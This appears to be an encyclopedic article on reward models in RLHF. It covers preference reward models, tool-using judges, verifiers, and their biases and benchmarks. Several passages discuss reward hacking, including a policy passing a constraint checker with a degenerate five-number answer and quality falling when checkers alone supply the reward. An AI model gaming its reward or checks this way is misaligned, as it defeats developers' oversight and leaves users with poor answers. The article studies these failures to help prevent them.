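# Tool-using language models as reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

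## How preference reward models work and what they cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the *policy*, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which of the two they would choose. Training then changes the policy so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. More generally, a reward model is any model that turns a response into a number for training or selection. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

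The usual reward model reads an answer and returns a score without checking anything in it. A newer kind runs code, searches the web or opens files before scoring. How much this helps depends on how the ordinary pipeline works and where it fails.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Engineers begin with a pretrained model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions. This is called supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives three reasons to go further rather than just write more and better examples: ideal answers are expensive to write, qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose a perfect one. So annotators look at two responses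 to the same prompt and mark the better one, producing a *preference pair*.

The pairs train the reward model. The policy then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each *rollout* (one complete attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls), and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

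The last stage does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the policy's response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy free to go anywhere can find text that scores well and is no good, which is one form of reward hacking.

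### Turning comparisons into scores

An annotator's label says which response won, and training needs a number for each. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

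Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.82 that people prefer the chosen response, and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18, the loss would be 1.70, and the correction to the weights would be about four and a half times as strong. Adding 10 to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the probability and loss stay the same. No particular score therefore means "correct". A score of 2.0 means only that people will probably prefer the response to one that scores 0.5.

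Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. The model generates no text before it outputs this number. A *preference reward model* is a reward model of this kind, trained on preference pairs and without tools.

Several algorithms can use the scores or the preference pairs behind them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each rollout's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward and limits how much a single update can change the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected responses relative to the frozen copy. Best-of-n samples n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any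 weights.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs a little more room because so many tool-using reward models appear alongside it. It drops PPO's learned estimate. The policy makes a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, and each rollout's advantage, the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

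Suppose a prompt has eight rollouts, each with a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If four pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each fail gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. Lambert notes that some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every rollout had the same result. Omitting the division also weakens the signal from problems that only one attempt solved.

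### What a score from the weights leaves unchecked

A preference reward model scores a response using only the text it is given and its weights, which do not change after training.

Arithmetic illustrates the difficulty. A response that gives 4,817 × 362 as 1,743,454 has one wrong digit (the product is 1,743,754) but may be otherwise perfect. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that language models working without tools get worse at arithmetic as the numbers grow, above all at multiplication, where they match surface patterns and get the middle digits wrong. They get the first digit right more often than the last, although the last is easier to compute. This is especially bad for a scorer, because a wrong product usually starts with the right digits. Language models have similar trouble with counting.

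A preference reward model scores a response in a single pass through the network, so it cannot write out its working or hand a calculation to a program, as models that answer questions can. *BeyondBench* (2025) tested nine models on the same kinds of task with and without tools. In one comparison, mean accuracy rose from 84.2% without tools to 96.4% with a calculator and 97.2% with code. Web search left it at 84.4%, so the tool has to suit the task. These figures measure how well models solve problems, not how well they judge other models' solutions, but a judge that cannot do a calculation is badly placed to mark it.

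Reward models' scores show this effect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model from Skywork, scored 98.4 at telling relevant answers from subtly off-topic ones and 96.7 on safety. It scored 77.6 on maths and 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and 66.3 was the highest score on such instructions among the leading models. A short program can check whether a response complied in any of these 160 cases, and the researchers used such programs to do so.

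The same comparison includes several *judges*, language models that write an assessment before they give a score or a choice. As a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 on maths, well above the Skywork model, but only 61.9 on precise instructions and 80.5 on relevance. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of writing an assessment first, but it does suggest that reasoning in text helps somewhat with maths and much less with counting letters. The factuality scores deserve more caution because Malik and colleagues labelled a response accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed on it, with spot checks by people. The Skywork model's 84.6 therefore partly measures agreement between models.

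Similarly, a scorer that reads code has to predict what the code would do, while a *checker*, a fixed program such as a unit test, runs the code and checks the result.

Reward models fail on recent facts for a different reason. The information may postdate their weights. In the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert gives the example of asking who is president today, which a model cannot answer reliably from its weights but can answer with one search. Liu and colleagues use a similar question in their running example of a preference pair, in which someone asks a chatbot who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was true as of its last update, and recommends checking a recent source. The short answer was once correct, as Zuma was president until 2018.

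### Why length and style can win instead

From that single pair, a reward model could learn the name Ramaphosa, which will be wrong once the president changes, or it could learn to prefer longer answers or polite caveats. The label does not distinguish between these lessons, and using any feature that helps predict the label reduces the Bradley–Terry loss.

In a hypothetical dataset where the longer response wins 60% of the time, a reward model that can measure only length can lower its average loss by always scoring the longer response 0.41 higher. The loss drops from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.673. This reduction is small, but the model can apply the same rule to every prompt without knowing anything about the subject. Checking a multiplication would reduce the loss far more on the prompts that contain one, if the model could do it.

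In real preference data, annotators' chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones more often than not, according to earlier findings cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The paper also lists other features that reward models learn to reward, including agreement with the user and invented supporting detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bullet lists and broad, vague statements. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes features as small as exclamation marks and bold text.

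*RM-Bench* (2024) tested how much style affects the ability of nearly 40 reward models to pick the correct response. The benchmark has each correct and each incorrect response in three styles, from plain to long and heavily formatted, and compares every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a pair is easy when the correct response has the fancier style and hard when the incorrect one does. In 2024, even the leading reward models struggled to beat chance on the hard pairs.

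Developers have since tried to reduce length bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems: a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model free of length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but picked the padded correct answers at a high rate, so its scores followed length rather than correctness. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, had the opposite bias and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

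The same experiments turned up a penalty for doubt. When the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and all five models scored a flat wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. (The annotator in the South African example had gone for the hedge.)

To correct length bias, Fein and colleagues find the direction in the network's internal state that separates long answers from short ones and subtract it, which closes most of the gap without lowering accuracy. The same method worked for hedging and answer position, but much less well for agreement with the user or the house style of particular language models. Cruder fixes have worse side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the lengths in the training data lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators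 wanted the longer response. Length bias is hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes better, and removing it does not make a reward model any better at multiplication.

### A judge that can look things up

People who label preference pairs open a search engine or a calculator when a comparison is hard. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, which introduced Themis, an early reward model with tools. A *tool-using judge* is likewise a judge that can run code, search or inspect an environment before giving its verdict.

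Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition for a judge with a Python interpreter, and it carries over to other tools. Let $x$ be the prompt, $Y$ the response or responses to judge, $J$ the judge and $I$ the tool. At step $k$ the judge writes some reasoning $t_k$ and a tool call $c_k$, the tool returns a result $o_k$, and all three join the record $s$:

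$$(t_k, c_k) \sim J(x, Y, s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus t_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "append". Software around the model runs each tool call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. After $T$ steps the judge stops calling tools and writes its verdict, $a \sim J(x, Y, s_T)$. The verdict can be a score for one response (*pointwise* judging), a choice between two (*pairwise*) or the best of several (*listwise*). The judge never sees a reference answer.

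Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of at most 50 words, and response A is elegant while response B is a bit flat. A tool-using judge runs a line of Python that splits each response at the spaces and counts the words. The counts are 57 for A and 46 for B, so the judge chooses B because A exceeds the limit. A preference reward model would have had to detect the seven extra words in a single pass, even though A's better prose would favor a higher score.

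The results $o_k$ are the only part of the record that the judge did not write, so only they can make its reward a *verified reward*, one that depends on a check against something outside the judge's own opinion. They do not guarantee this, because the judge still chooses what to test, writes the test, and interprets the output. If its script counts the wrong thing, the result will be wrong even though it is an exact number.

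### Where the judge enters the pipeline

A tool-using judge can label preference pairs in place of an annotator. Lambert describes how developers already use judges without tools to produce preference data in bulk, and a judge with tools can do the same job. It runs once for each pair, before training starts, so it can be slow. But its checks affect the policy only indirectly. If the pairs are used to train a preference reward model, that model scores every new response from its weights alone, so it judges an unchecked sum by whether it looks right. If the pairs are used for DPO, the policy learns only from checked comparisons of old responses.

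The second place is selection. In best-of-n, the judge examines the candidates, one at a time or as a list, so it checks the same response that the user will see. The policy's weights don't change, so a mistaken verdict affects only one answer. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winners, a method called rejection sampling, in which case mistaken verdicts affect the policy's later answers too.

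Finally, the judge can supply the reward during reinforcement learning, as Themis did with PPO. This is the most direct of the three uses and the most demanding. The judge checks each new rollout, including kinds of response that no annotator ever saw. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts and GRPO groups of eight, one pass through the prompts would take 248,000 verdicts, each with its own tool calls, and the policy would adapt to the judge's errors during training.

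### Reward models for tool calls

Two papers from 2025 use the name ToolRM for reward models that score an agent's tool calls but do not use tools themselves.

In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry preference reward model on 180,000 examples. The model takes a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the agent's proposed call, and returns a single number. In a typical test case, the user's request implies six players but the agent's call sets the player count to five. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues at the University of Macau and Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained judges that are also called ToolRM. These judges write a critique of two candidate calls and choose the better one. They were trained using GRPO on 30,000 pairs, which were labelled by fixed rules that compared the calls with known correct ones.

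Reading is enough to catch many of these errors, because the request and the faulty call are both in the text. Incorrect parameter values, like the five players, account for 650 of the 1,500 cases in the IBM benchmark. But neither model executes the call, so neither can detect that a correctly written booking request returned an error or booked the wrong flight because the airline's database was out of date.

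## Deciding what to verify and what to leave to preference

A developer can execute an agent's booking request to check whether the booking went through, but still depends on people's preferences to judge whether the agent's message to the customer was courteous. Most prompts contain both kinds of requirement, so the developer has to decide which to check and which to leave to a score learned from preferences.

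### Two estimation problems

Preference modelling has to infer the Bradley–Terry model's hidden scores from noisy comparisons by people who, as Liu and colleagues point out, differ in expertise, attention and values. A common refinement of the model gives each annotator a reliability $b$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(b\,[\,r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\,]\big)$$

When the scores differ by 1.5, an annotator with $b = 1$ picks the better response 82% of the time, and one with $b = 0.2$ only 57%. If 60% of people would prefer response A to response B, it takes about 100 labels to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence. Few datasets have close to that many labels per pair, so the reward model pools evidence across thousands of prompts, which is how it learns shortcuts such as relying on length.

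A verifier returns 1 or 0 and usually gives the same result when run again, but the 1s may be rare. Liu and colleagues compare this to a bandit problem with sparse rewards, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines that seldom pay. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, every attempt fails in 92% of GRPO groups of eight, and those groups give no training signal. A preference score nearly always differs between responses, so it gives the policy some direction even when all eight are poor.

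Verifiers also make mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that verifiers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "3 hours" when the reference answer is "180 minutes". Preference reward models tend to make the opposite error and reward bad responses. The larger limitation is that a verifier checks only some qualities of a response. For example, a unit test checks whether a function returns the right values, but not whether the code is readable.

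### Why a preference score has no pass mark

The constant that can be added to Bradley–Terry scores without changing the loss need not be the same for every prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define new scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels from every term of the loss. A reward model that scores three summaries 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0 would therefore fit the data as well as one that scores them −11.9, −12.6 and −14.0.

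Training a policy doesn't require the missing constant. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes $c(x)$. DPO depends on the same cancellation, because its reward formula contains a term that varies only with the prompt and can't be computed in practice. But with the constant gone, the policy's update doesn't depend on whether any response was good enough. Four bad responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get exactly the same advantages as four good ones with scores of 11, 12, 13 and 14. The best of the bad responses gets an advantage of +1.34, so the policy learns to produce more like it. A pass/fail check would give all four bad responses 0, and the group would have no effect. Best-of-n has the same weakness, since it returns the highest-scoring response even when all of them are bad.

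Annotators could put scores for different prompts on a common scale by comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons improved reward models considerably, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar. Even then, adding the same constant to every score in the dataset would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for any use that needs a probability of being correct, such as a safety gate. For that step, someone has to give individual responses pass/fail labels for correctness.

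Even the ranking may be unreliable. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each result corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A should score 2 higher than C and be chosen over it 88% of the time. If annotators actually choose A over C only 60% of the time, perhaps because C has a tidy bullet list, no set of scores fits all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that annotators' uneven attention generally produces such mismatches, and that the fitted scores can then reverse the order people would choose on reflection. A consistent habit, such as always favouring a familiar format, is harder to notice because Bradley–Terry scores can fit it perfectly.

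### Turning one kind of label into the other

Checks can produce preference pairs. A developer samples several responses to a prompt, runs the checker, and pairs each response that passes with each one that fails. If four of eight responses pass, this gives 16 pairs, but if all eight pass, it gives none. Xu and colleagues used this method on checkable prompts to make some of the training pairs for TIR-Judge, their judge with a Python interpreter. Wang and colleagues used human labels instead of a checker to build PrincipleBench, a test of 487 pairs. In each pair, three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a stated principle and the other did not. A preference pair records only which response is better, not whether either one passed.

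Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) makes the opposite conversion, starting from people's opinions. The NVIDIA researchers used a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators had written paragraphs of feedback on two responses to each of 40,821 prompts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the principles behind each paragraph, quoted the words that supported each principle, and labeled whether the response satisfied it with yes, no or partially. For example, it extracted "includes inline comments: no" from a paragraph about a coding answer.

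The researchers then dropped principles whose quotation did not match the feedback (2.2%), the catch-all principle "helpfulness", and every principle answered "partially" (13.8%), since annotators don't agree on how much "partially" means. The strictest filter kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised one with nearly the same meaning. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases.

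With these labels the researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer Yes or No, given a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a principle $p$. The reward is

$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A probability of 0.5 for Yes gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero, where Yes and No are equally likely. The zero is only approximate, because 64.6% of the training labels were Yes and that may shift all the rewards upwards. The model generates a single token in less than a tenth of a second. A second version, built on Qwen3-32B and trained with GRPO, reasons in text before it answers and takes more than ten seconds.

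The table compares both with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. JudgeBench mainly tests whether a reward model can recognise the correct response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, maths | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/no principles, one token | 83.6 | 80.5 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
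| Yes/no principles, with reasoning | 86.2 | 83.4 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Principles alone help most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the incorrect response has the fancier style. A model asked only about accuracy is evidently less swayed by formatting. Principles alone gave no gain on maths, where asking a model whether an answer is correct does not help if it cannot work out the answer. The maths score rose to 92.0 when reasoning was added, and another reasoning judge, trained on ordinary preferences over similar data, scored 91.4.

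The JudgeBench gain calls for some caution because the researchers supplied a different principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the one-token model's score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only two points above Bradley–Terry. For the reasoning problems they chose "ethical compliance", which has so little to do with reasoning that they may have picked it because it scored well.

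They also used the reasoning version to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-32B. On Arena Hard v2, which compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini, the policy rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when trained on the Bradley–Terry scores. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests, the scores were 67.6 before training, 70.3 with the principles and 67.4 with Bradley–Terry. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the principles, because the RLBFF reward model also reasons and the Bradley–Terry one doesn't. Both versions of RLBFF produce a pass/fail label, but it is an opinion formed by reading rather than a verified reward, because the model doesn't run anything or look anything up.

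### A pairwise reward for creative writing

Because creative writing has no answer to look up, *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole reward from comparisons instead of an absolute standard. Its judge, also based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads two pieces of writing, writes principles suited to the task, criticises both pieces and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

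The Alibaba team trained the judge using human preference labels as ground truth, so its reward depended on something outside its own opinion. They took about 10,000 of their clearest writing pairs and first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude favoured whichever piece came first about 60% of the time, so they kept only pairs that it had judged correctly in both orders. They then used GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the judge scored the human choice at least two points higher, a smaller positive reward when the margin was less than two points, and −1 when it scored the human choice lower.

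To compute the policy's reward, the algorithm has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and picks one at random as the reference. Every response that the judge scores above the reference gets +1, and the rest get −1. If most of the group gets the same reward, for instance 13 or more out of 16 responses, the algorithm discards the prompt. The reference improves along with the policy, so the policy is always compared with responses of similar quality. But +1 means only that the judge scored a response above another from the same group, so some stories can earn +1 even when all sixteen are dull.

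The pairwise model was a poor judge of fixed pairs. It agreed with people on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the team's preference reward model and 50% for guessing. Yet the policy it trained from the base model wrote better on the team's own test, scoring 3.84 against 2.83 for a policy trained with GRPO on the preference reward model's scores. The policy trained on preference scores did better on the public WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29), even though it had begun to produce gibberish during training. Its responses averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 spent explaining how well it had met the request. The pairwise policy's responses averaged 1,292, including 58 of such explanation.

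This is fair evidence that comparisons within a group are harder to exploit than a single score, although the two runs also used different algorithms. The advantage is less clear when training starts from a fine-tuned model. People compared 166 pairs of responses and preferred the one from the pairwise policy in 28 cases and the one from the score-trained policy in 18, with 120 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

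### Should checks replace preferences?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference tuning as using a learned judge to teach taste, and training on verifiable rewards as using a program to teach judgement. One view is that programs should replace learned judges wherever a task can be made checkable. Programs take little compute to run, their scoring does not drift, and a policy cannot raise its score through flattery.

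Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, take this idea furthest by using programs to check responses even to open-ended prompts. They collect up to three good reference answers to each prompt. A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks out short keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the reference text. It also writes small Python functions that test for the reference's length and formatting. During training, a program measures how many keywords a response contains in the same order as a reference, runs the Python functions, and averages the two results.

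On five benchmarks of open-ended requests, this reward beat a strong preference reward model from Skywork for all four Qwen models tested. A 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 31.1 with this reward and 28.8 with the preference scores, and a 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 46.4 and 44.5, respectively. In three of the four cases, the largest gain came on a benchmark of explicit constraints, where one would expect checks to help most. The result is good evidence that training does not require preference scores. It does not show that a program can check taste, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers and its preferences therefore entered the reward. The program measures resemblance to those answers, so an excellent answer in different words would score badly.

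*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a checker is the whole reward, a poor answer can still earn it. The paper's prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can test. One prompt required exactly five numbers in the response, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the checker by answering "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three judges gave this answer 2.00 out of 10 for quality, and gave 9.33 to the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

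Training on the checkers alone made this worse. Across five model configurations, the average rate of satisfied constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Yoon and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response. The checker represents the first term on the right, whether the response meets the constraints, but nothing in the reward represents the second, whether the response is a plausible reply to the request. To fill this gap, CALIF adds a small bonus when the frozen copy of the policy assigns the response about the same likelihood, given the request alone, as its own earlier answers. A suspiciously likely response, such as one that repeats itself, gets no bonus.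 With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. The checker therefore needed a second reward signal, which in this case didn't come from a preference reward model.

The opposing view, which developers mostly follow, is that verifiable and preference rewards complement each other. Lambert assigns style and hard-to-quantify preferences to preference tuning, and checkable domains to verifiable rewards. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-branch reward system for a model that handles images and text. Geometric measures or an answer-checking model score tasks with a known answer, and a pairwise preference judge with some fixed constraints scores open-ended tasks.

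In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much each reward contributes. Most comparisons of the two rewards change the prompts as well as the reward. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts at a time. The preference scores came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that was not given reference answers. In the table, MATH500 and AIME test maths, MBPP tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2 tests open-ended conversation.

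| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Maths, preference score | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, preference score | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Maths with verifier, then chat with preference score | 83.2 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 48.8 |

The conversation results support the complementary view. No verifier run scored above 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, whichever prompts it used. The maths results are more surprising, because a reward model that cannot reliably check a sum produced most of the gain that the verifier did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode some aspects of correctness. The runs also lasted only 60 updates, so the policy had little time to find wrong answers that look right. The verifier kept a small lead on code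 and on AIME, the hardest of the maths tests. Using the verifier first and the preference score second gave the best maths scores, though that run had twice as much training.

Neither position fully holds up in these tests. Checks can't replace preferences when they cover only part of the request, and a reference answer lets them cover more only by relying on someone's taste. The view that checks and preferences are complementary holds up better, but assigning each task to one or the other, as STEP3-VL-10B does, would not have prevented the five-numbers response. That prompt counts as checkable because a program can test the constraint, but there is no test for the explanation the user asked for. It makes more sense to divide the requirements within each prompt between checks and preferences.

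### Sorting the requirements of one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "In 200 words, with sources, explain to a ten-year-old why coral reefs are turning white." A developer first lists everything a good answer must do, including what the user took for granted. A language model can draft this list. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a language model turns each instruction into a fixed set of yes/no criteria before training, and the reward is the fraction of those criteria that a response meets.

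The developer then assigns each requirement that a fixed program could decide for any response to a checker. If a program couldn't decide it but something outside the response would, such as a web page or a calculation, the requirement goes to a tool-using judge, because finding and reading that evidence takes some intelligence. A preference score is the right tool for the remaining requirements, on which sensible people could look everything up and still disagree.

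| Requirement | Test | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| 180 to 220 words, leaving out the source list | Count the words | Checker |
| At least two sources, with links that open | Request each page | Checker |
| Each source supports the sentence that cites it | Read the page and compare | Tool-using judge |
| The facts are right and up to date | Search for each claim | Tool-using judge |
| The answer gives the actual cause | Look up the cause and look for it in the answer | Tool-using judge |
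| Nothing in it would badly frighten a child | Ask a yes/no question | Judge, with nothing to look up |
| A ten-year-old could follow it and would want to | Compare responses | Preference score |

Some of these requirements involved a decision about how to check them. "200 words" became a range, because a checker that required exactly 200 would fail nearly every good answer. "With sources" became two requirements, because a program can check that a link opens but not that the page is about coral. Whether a response would frighten a child is a matter of opinion, which would normally be left to the preference score. But a preference score has no pass mark, so if all eight responses were frightening, the least frightening would still earn a reward. A yes/no question in the style of RLBFF at least sets a minimum, though the answer is unverified.

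Reading level is better judged by preference comparisons than by a readability formula, provided that the annotators know ten-year-olds. It is the requirement most easily mistaken for one to verify, because a program can compute a score from the lengths of words and sentences. A policy trained on that score could raise it by splitting sentences in half, which doesn't make the role of algae in coral any easier to understand. A general preference reward model has probably learned what adults like to read, so it may judge reading level for children poorly.

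Before training, the developer can test the list of checks by writing the worst response that passes all six. In this case it might be a dozen true sentences about reefs, in no particular order and in the tone of an encyclopedia. Each sentence has a working link to a page that supports it, and one mentions that warm water makes corals expel their algae. Only the preference score can penalize this response. If it gets a higher preference score than a plain, friendly explanation, the developer needs another criterion or better comparisons. The developer decides separately, when choosing how to combine the rewards, how far a high preference score should make up for a failed check.

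## Giving a judge tools by prompting or fine-tuning

A judge must be able to open a web page to check that it supports a claim, or run a function to check that it returns the right values. The easiest way to build such a judge is to connect a strong chat model to a search engine and a code interpreter and explain in the prompt when to use them. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on recorded examples of judging with tools, which takes more work but can produce a small model whose scores serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

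### A judge built from prompts

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Cambridge describe an evaluation agent that compares two responses to a prompt and needs no training. The agent makes a fixed sequence of calls to a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o and can fall back on an ordinary judge.

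The sequence starts with a domain assessment, in which the model reads each response separately and fills in a short form. The form has one question for the coding tool, whether the text might benefit from running code, and a similar one for the maths tool. It has five for the fact-checking tool, including whether the text could come from a wiki page and how confident the model is, from 0 to 5, that a web search would help to pick the better response. Simple rules turn the answers into a yes or no for each tool.

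The agent then runs the tools it has selected:

- The fact checker splits a response into single claims, searches the web for each one, and marks it true or false.
- The code checker passes the response to OpenAI's code interpreter, with instructions to mark it like a student's work. The interpreter writes unit tests and runs them, and only its conclusion goes back to the agent.
- The maths checker uses the same interpreter with a different prompt, which asks for code that validates the answer. Findeis and colleagues added it because the general coding setup had worked poorly on maths in early tests.

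For the final decision, the model receives the prompt, both responses and all the tool results. It writes a short justification and names the better response. It doesn't have to choose the response with fewer errors, since a false claim may be irrelevant.

If the assessment selects no tool for either response, the agent returns the ordinary judge's verdict. If it selects tools for only one response, the agent picks at random between the ordinary verdict and the tool-based one. The fallback exists because a tool can make the verdict worse on prompts it wasn't made for.

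The design is deliberately rigid because Findeis and colleagues found that prototypes with more freedom were unreliable. They also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the fixed steps. This brought no notable improvement on any of four datasets, and the software often could not extract a verdict from the output.

### Where the tools helped

For the factual test, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each of 100 questions, then manually inserted one to three errors into one of the two. In one pair, the worse answer says the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys instead of eight and mentions sabotage as a possible reason for the lean.

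Tools helped a GPT-4o judge much less when it had a better prompt. With a simple prompt that just asks for the better text, GPT-4o chose the accurate answer in 63% of pairs without tools and 81% with them. The prompt from ArenaHard, a public benchmark, tells the judge to write its own answer first and compare. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. The tool-using agent was practically the same in both comparisons, because it fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of the pairs.

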